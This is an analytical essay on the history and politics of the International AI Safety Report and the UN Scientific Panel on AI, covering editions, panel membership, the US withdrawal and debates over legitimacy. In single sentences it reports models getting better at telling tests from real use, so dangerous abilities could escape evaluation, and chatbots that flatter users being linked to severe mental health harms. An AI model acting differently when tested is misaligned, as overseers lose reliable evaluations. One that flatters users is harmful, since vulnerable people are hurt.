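The report has had four names. At the Bletchley summit it was called the "State of the Science" Report. It became the International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety in February 2024, when Donelan and Bengio announced the panel's members, according to IndiaAI. The first version appeared that May as the International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI. Since January 2025 it has been called the International AI Safety Report, or Safety Report for short.

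| Publication | Date | Summit it preceded | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interim report | 17 May 2024 | Seoul | Capabilities, risks and technical safeguards |
| First full report | 29 January 2025 | Paris | Capabilities, risks and technical safeguards |
| First Key Update | 15 October 2025 | None | New capabilities and what they mean for risk |
| Second Key Update | 25 November 2025 | None | Safeguards and risk management |
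| Second full report | 3 February 2026 | Delhi | Risks at the frontier of AI |

The UK government's interim *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* is now mostly of historical interest. Its panel had nominees from 30 countries, the EU and the UN. According to the report, general-purpose AI was improving rapidly by many measures, but researchers disputed whether it had made real progress on problems such as causal reasoning. Experts expected anything from slow to extremely rapid progress, and they disagreed about whether humanity could lose control of AI with catastrophic results. There was more evidence for the report's warnings about fraud, disinformation and biased decisions. The report found limitations in every technical method for reducing the risks.

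The UK had planned to publish the full report in the last quarter of 2024, but it came out a few weeks late. A hundred experts contributed to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), including nominees from 30 countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN. It sorts the risks into malicious use, malfunctions and "systemic" risks, which are harms from the wide adoption of AI, such as disruption to labour markets.

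The International AI Safety Report also describes an "evidence dilemma", which its 2026 edition discusses again. Governments that act before they have good evidence may get stuck with measures that don't work, but if they wait for conclusive evidence, harm may occur first. Sunak used only the first of these risks when he argued for understanding AI before regulating it. The report gives both equal weight and leaves the choice to governments.

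In *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl explained that they were publishing shorter Key Updates between the full editions because, by autumn 2025, a yearly report was too slow. With new training techniques, models had learned to reason step by step and to work on their own for longer. In the foreword to the October update, *International AI Safety Report 2025: First Key Update*, Bengio (2025) warned that these advances made biological risks, cybersecurity and the oversight of AI systems harder to manage. The November update, *International AI Safety Report 2025: Second Key Update* (Bengio, 2025), covered the response to such risks. Developers had better ways of training safer models and monitoring their output, but Bengio added that it was often uncertain how well these measures prevented harm.

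The second full report, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), came out in February 2026 with contributions from more than 100 experts. It lists nominees from 29 countries, not including the United States, and from the UN, the OECD and the EU. By then leading systems had reached gold-medal standard on International Mathematical Olympiad questions. Coding agents could reliably finish some tasks that would take a programmer about half an hour, up from less than ten minutes a year earlier, yet the same systems could fail to count the objects in a picture. At least 700 million people used leading AI systems every week, but in much of Africa, Asia and Latin America probably fewer than one person in ten used AI.

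The evidence on risk had also become more concrete. Several companies had released models with extra safeguards in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help a novice make a biological weapon. Criminals and groups linked to governments were using AI in real cyberattacks. Models had also become better at telling a test from real use, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed until after release. Twelve companies published or updated plans for managing such risks in 2025, though most risk management was still voluntary.

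Bengio and his colleagues narrowed this edition by leaving out bias, privacy, copyright and AI's effects on the environment, which the 2025 report had included, but they kept labour markets and human autonomy. They wanted to concentrate on risks at the frontier, where the evidence was most uncertain, and to complement the UN Scientific Panel's work on wider concerns. This is close to the division of labour that Pouget and colleagues had recommended in 2024. It works only if the UN panel covers what the Safety Report has dropped, but the panel's first thematic brief, on the Hugging Face breach, also dealt with a frontier risk.

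### Still looking for a home

The UK never planned to host the report permanently. In the February 2024 rules, it asked the secretariat to look at options beyond that year, and it hoped to announce a plan before the full report was published. By the time the report appeared in January 2025, the UK had agreed with the other countries to keep the secretariat going "until a suitable long-term international home is agreed". Bengio would stay on as chair for 2025.

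Bengio was still chair in February 2026, and the secretariat was still in the UK, although it now included five people from Mila, the Quebec AI institute he founded, alongside nine from the AI Security Institute. The British state still owned the copyright. Bengio said in Delhi that month that he was committed to continuing to support such reports, but his commitment did not provide a host or a budget for them.

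Pouget and colleagues had advised keeping the British arrangement until something else was ready, because winning support for a new process, negotiating its terms and hiring staff would take time, and the report could lose momentum in the meantime. That is a good reason to wait, but one government can end the arrangement, and the project depends heavily on one scientist.

The summits where Bengio presents the reports have a similar weakness. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Schuler and colleagues, 2026), a briefing Bengio co-wrote, criticises the series for still relying on an ad hoc secretariat and on agendas set by each host, and calls for something more durable. Geneva will host the next summit on 21 and 22 June 2027 (Swiss Federal Office of Communications, *Geneva AI Summit 2027*, 2026). If the Safety Report keeps to its usual timing, a third full edition would be due before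 then.

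## How other governments responded

Every government at the Bletchley summit agreed to support a report on frontier AI, and all of them eventually nominated an expert to advise on it. Neither step obliged them to accept its findings. Few governments have endorsed a finished edition, and in February 2026 the United States declined to back one. That month it also voted against the appointment of the UN Scientific Panel, a separate body with a much broader subject.

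### What the summit agreed to

On 2 November 2023 Sunak told the summit that "the whole international community has agreed" to the expert panel he had proposed a week earlier. In the UK Government's published text, he added that every country had committed to nominate experts, with the support of the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres.

The UK government's statement as chair, issued the same day, was more modest. It recorded an agreement among the EU and the 29 countries represented at Bletchley Park, far from the whole international community. They had agreed to Bengio's report and its advisory panel, not the panel Sunak had described, and the statement did not mention a promise by each of them to nominate someone.

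According to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), all the countries at the summit "welcomed the UK's initiative", and their digital ministers were pleased to commit to working together on the report. As host, the UK had good reason to stress agreement, but there is no sign that any government objected. *The UK AI Safety Summit Opened a New Chapter in AI Diplomacy* (Cuéllar, 2023) also described support for a group of scientists led by Bengio, and expressed hope that it would be the first step towards a permanent organisation. Cuéllar attended the summit but was hardly neutral, having signed the IPAIS proposal the week before.

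The report probably attracted so much support because governments only had to suggest an adviser to support it. The summit also produced an agreement to test new models before release, but the chair's summary attributes it only to "a number of countries" and the companies. Testing would require a government to build up technical staff and get access to private models.

### Where the main governments stood

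The US joined the agreement, but the Biden administration's opinion of the panel is otherwise undocumented. Its reported rivalry with the UK concerned other matters. The main example in Bloomberg News' *Rishi Sunak Finds US Reluctant to Give Ground on AI Safety* (2023) was the safety institute that Sunak had announced as the world's first. Gina Raimondo, the US commerce secretary, announced an American institute at the summit and said that although countries had to work together, "we will compete as nations". Vice President Kamala Harris drew attention away from the summit by giving a speech on US policy elsewhere. Officials from both countries played down the tension, and a British official said the Americans had shared their plans for an institute months earlier.

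The EU also agreed to support the report, but Ursula von der Leyen did not mention it in her prepared remarks. In *Remarks of President von der Leyen* (2023), she recalled that she had once thought about "something like the IPCC for climate", and said the debate since then had clarified what was needed. She now wanted independent scientists with public funding and access to supercomputers, international standards for testing, reports on every serious incident, and a system of alerts. She also called for binding rules, which Sunak did not want to rush. Although they disagreed about regulation, her call for independent scientists was compatible with his panel. But she no longer seemed to think that a body like the IPCC should be the centrepiece.

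China signed the summit's declaration and joined the agreement on the report. Sunak presented this as an answer to people who had said the UK should not invite China or would never get it to agree. The Chinese government's view of the panel itself is undocumented. The chair's summary mentions China's Global AI Governance Initiative, a proposal for international rules, but only in a list of other projects that participants had brought up.

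France and Canada had proposed IPAI five years earlier, but neither seems to have commented publicly on the new panel at the summit. France agreed to host a later summit. Canada's industry minister, François-Philippe Champagne, chaired a discussion of how people could misuse frontier AI, according to the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023 Roundtable Chairs' Summaries* (2023).

UN Secretary-General António Guterres gave the clearest response. In *Secretary-General's Statement at the UK AI Safety Summit* (2023), he said the British report "can play an important role" in informing a UN advisory body on AI that he had launched the previous week. He called that body "truly universal" and said universality meant that no country or group of countries could dominate. He therefore supported the report as a contribution to the UN's work. The UK accepted at least part of this. In *PM meeting with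 Secretary-General of the United Nations António Guterres* (2023), Sunak looked forward to the UN body's recommendations, which the report would inform. But the timing was awkward because Guterres wanted preliminary recommendations by the end of 2023, and the first version of the report was not due until the following spring.

### The experts governments sent

The UK announced the Expert Advisory Panel on 1 February 2024. It had 32 members, nominated by 30 countries, the EU and the UN, according to the UK government's *International expertise to drive International AI Safety Report*. The members included Hiroaki Kitano, the chief technology officer of Sony; Amandeep Gill, the UN's envoy on technology; and Angela McLean, the British government's chief scientific adviser.

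By July 2025 the OECD had joined, bringing the panel to 33 seats. Kitano and Gill were still members. Chris Johnson, the chief scientific adviser in the UK's technology department, had replaced McLean. The seats for Australia and the Philippines were empty, so the UK government's list for that month has 31 names.

More than half of these 31 people worked for governments or international organisations. France sent its national coordinator for AI, Kenya an official from its ICT ministry, and the EU an adviser from the European AI Office. The American nominee, Abby Warren, was a lawyer at the Commerce Department. Brazil, Chile, China and India chose academics. Japan's nominee was a Sony executive, and Mexico's ran a company called LobsterTel. Companies could not nominate anyone, but governments could choose company employees.

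The panel was made up of officials rather than the academics the UK had envisaged in October 2023. Officials know what their governments need from a report and can take its findings back to a ministry. They may also find it harder than academics would to accept findings that embarrass their governments. That matters less than under Sunak's original plan, since Bengio can overrule them.

Official descriptions of the panel's size are confusing. Bloomberg counted 28 nations behind the summit's declaration, while the chair's statement lists 29 countries as represented. New Zealand is not on that list but also has a seat, bringing the number of countries to 30. In May 2024, a UK government press release described the research as "supported by over 30 nations", counting the EU and the UN separately. The 2026 edition has nominees from "over 30 countries and international organisations", a total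 that combines 29 countries with the EU, the OECD and the UN, which makes it easy to miss that a country had left.

### The United States steps back

In October 2025, Bengio still described the panel as having representatives from 30 countries. The second full Safety Report, published on 3 February 2026, listed 29. The United States was the only country on the July list that was missing from the report.

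Bengio confirmed that the US had commented on earlier drafts but declined to sign the final version. The report's published procedure has no step at which governments sign, so the US probably did not want to be named in it as a supporter. The administration gave no public reason, and the Commerce Department did not respond to a request for comment. The US had left the Paris climate agreement and the World Health Organization the month before, so it may have been retreating from international commitments in general. Or it may have disliked something in the report.

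| | Agreed to support a report, November 2023 | Nominee, July 2025 | Named in the 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Yes | Commerce Department lawyer | No |
| EU | Yes | Adviser at the European AI Office | Yes |
| China | Yes | Professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences | Yes |
| France | Yes | National coordinator for AI | Yes |
| Canada | Yes | Chief science advisor | Yes |
| UN | Supported by Guterres | Envoy on technology | Yes |

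The US government's withdrawal did little damage to the report's science. Researchers at Stanford, Harvard, MIT and Berkeley helped write it, and several American AI companies reviewed it. The political damage was greater, because the US government has more influence than any other over the companies that build frontier models.

The governments that stayed did not necessarily endorse the findings either, though two came close in their forewords to the 2026 edition. Kanishka Narayan, the UK's minister for AI, was "delighted to present" the report and called it an essential tool for policymakers. Ashwini Vaishnaw, India's technology minister, praised its practical approaches to testing models and limiting dangerous capabilities, but added that for India and other developing countries safety was closely tied to inclusion and fair access to computing power and data. The report records only a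 nomination for each of the other 27 countries.

### A separate panel at the UN

The UN Scientific Panel originated separately from Sunak's proposal. In October 2023, Guterres launched an advisory body whose tasks included recommending how to build scientific consensus on AI's risks. According to Minkara, the UN panel is the direct product of one of that body's recommendations. The General Assembly created it on 26 August 2025, along with a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments discuss policy.

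The panel's 40 experts serve for three years in a personal capacity. The panel reviews existing research, as the Safety Report does, but it has to cover AI's opportunities and its effects on society as well as its risks. According to Newsday, Guterres chose the experts from more than 2,600 candidates after a review by three UN bodies. He then asked the General Assembly to appoint them.

On 12 February 2026, the UN General Assembly approved the 40 members of its AI panel by 117 votes to 2. The US and Paraguay voted against, Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and another 72 member states did not vote. Six months earlier, the US had let the resolution creating the panel pass by consensus, although it demanded a recorded vote on another resolution at the same meeting, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*.

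The American delegate, Lauren Lovelace, objected that the panel went far beyond the UN's "mandate and competence". She argued that the UN should focus on peace, human rights and humanitarian aid, and not try to regulate or stifle a technology that would decide economic and strategic competition. The US would not cede authority over AI to bodies that authoritarian governments might influence, and it was concerned that the panel's members had not been selected transparently. It preferred to work with "like-minded nations", and in June 2026, 34 other countries signed an American statement on a pro-growth approach to AI.

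Supporters of the panel replied that countries without large AI industries needed a source of knowledge they could trust. Guterres said it would let all member states take part "on an equal footing", whatever their technological capacity. The Group of 77 (2026), a bloc of developing countries speaking jointly with China, regretted that anyone had called a vote. It wanted impartial scientific guidance so that its members could manage AI's risks, use its opportunities and design their own policies. Spain's delegate argued that AI made countries depend on each other in ways no state could govern alone, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*.

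The supporters had the better argument on regulation. UNRIC's *UN AI panel begins work on global impact study* explains that the panel cannot set rules, enforce standards or prescribe policy. The US had similarly worried that IPAI would hold back its companies. The objection has a little more force this time, because the panel reports to a forum where governments discuss policy, and the Group of 77 wants the panel's findings to inform those discussions. But governments can still reject a policy without stopping scientists from describing the technology.

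The complaint about the selection was harder to dismiss, and Ukraine also had doubts about the members. It abstained, saying the Russian expert had close links to a state-owned bank, which could be a conflict of interest. The British delegate supported the panel but urged its members to publish rules for handling evidence and disagreements.

### The preliminary report

The panel released its first report on 1 July 2026, less than five months after the vote. According to the United Nations (2026), it covers seven areas, including the economy, human rights, children's safety and the environment, and a comprehensive report will follow in 2027. The panel found that AI's capabilities were advancing faster than safeguards. It also described a version of the Safety Report's evidence dilemma, in which clear evidence may come too late to be useful.

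*A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) highlights findings that reflect the panel's wider remit. The panel found that the US had about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15%. It documented links between severe mental health problems and chatbots that flatter their users, and argued that poorer countries need the skills and institutions to influence how AI develops, not just access to it. Like the Safety Report, the panel made no policy recommendations, because its co-chairs thought these would politicise the evidence.

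Governments wanted different things from the panel. At the vote in February, China asked it to treat capacity-building (helping countries develop their own skills and infrastructure) as a "core issue". In June, India's ambassador, Parvathaneni (2026), said in *Interactive dialogue by the co-chairs of the Independent International Scientific Panel* that risks should not become the panel's "sole focus" and asked it to pay equal attention to how developing countries could benefit. More than 1,500 written submissions came in before the first Global Dialogue, held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. In these, governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first.

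The US attended the Dialogue despite its vote, but the White House adviser it sent, Katie Strickland, spoke about AI adoption, economic growth and liberty. The EU's representative stressed the need for a credible and independent scientific baseline. China took part while also building its own institution, the World AI Cooperation Organization, which 29 countries signed up to that month. By September, President Donald Trump wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", a position that Gold (2026), in *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety*, contrasted even with Xi Jinping's.

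### Two claims to legitimacy

The UN panel has a much better claim to represent the world. All 193 member states could vote on its members, who come from 37 countries, according to Mila. The UK drew up the initial invitation list for the Safety Report, chose its chair and still provides much of its staff. The UN's experts also write their own report, whereas the nominees on the Expert Advisory Panel can only comment on Bengio's.

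Governments that voted for the UN panel's members have not agreed to what those members write. Oweke explains in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that the panel has no equivalent of the IPCC's plenary, where governments set the rules and approve summaries. Oweke, who represented developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, recalls that these countries wanted governments to have some link to the panel and more say in nominations. Richer countries fiercely opposed anything that might let governments influence it. The result was a vague resolution that left the experts to write their own procedures. The Safety Report's rules on authorship, sources and dissent were published before its first version came out, so it was better prepared than the UN panel in this respect.

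Critics doubt that the UN panel has shown it is independent. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, point out that the panel names its funders (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) but not how much they gave or on what conditions. It had also published no declarations of its members' interests. Oweke counts four members whose main jobs are at large American technology companies. Tucker and colleagues say the missing information is not evidence that anyone has captured the panel, but they want a standing committee to deal with conflicts of interest. One of them, Virginia Dignum, sat on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel.

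They also object to how the report handles disagreement. The panel's mandate is to document both consensus and dispute, but the preliminary report presents a broad consensus and notes only that "no member endorses every point". By contrast, a dissenting nominee to the Expert Advisory Panel can ask for a footnote. The preliminary report also doesn't explain why frontier AI and catastrophic risk get more space than the harms of existing systems. Tucker and colleagues suspect that this reflects the research interests of some of the panel's best-known members.

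Bengio is the most obvious link between the Safety Report and the UN panel, since he chairs the first and leads the second with Maria Ressa, the Nobel Peace Prize-winning journalist. The Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence's *Preliminary Report* (2026) lists as a member Teresa Ludermir, a Brazilian computer scientist who was also a senior adviser to the 2026 Safety Report. Gill holds the UN's seat on the Expert Advisory Panel, and the UN panel's secretariat is in the UN office for digital technologies, which is his area of responsibility. These connections should make it easier to avoid duplicated work, but they also mean that the two reports are not fully independent assessments. Tanner and colleagues recount that experts at a July 2026 meeting noticed that both reports warned about jobs, biosecurity and human autonomy, and that agreement is weaker evidence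 than it would be if the reports had no people in common.
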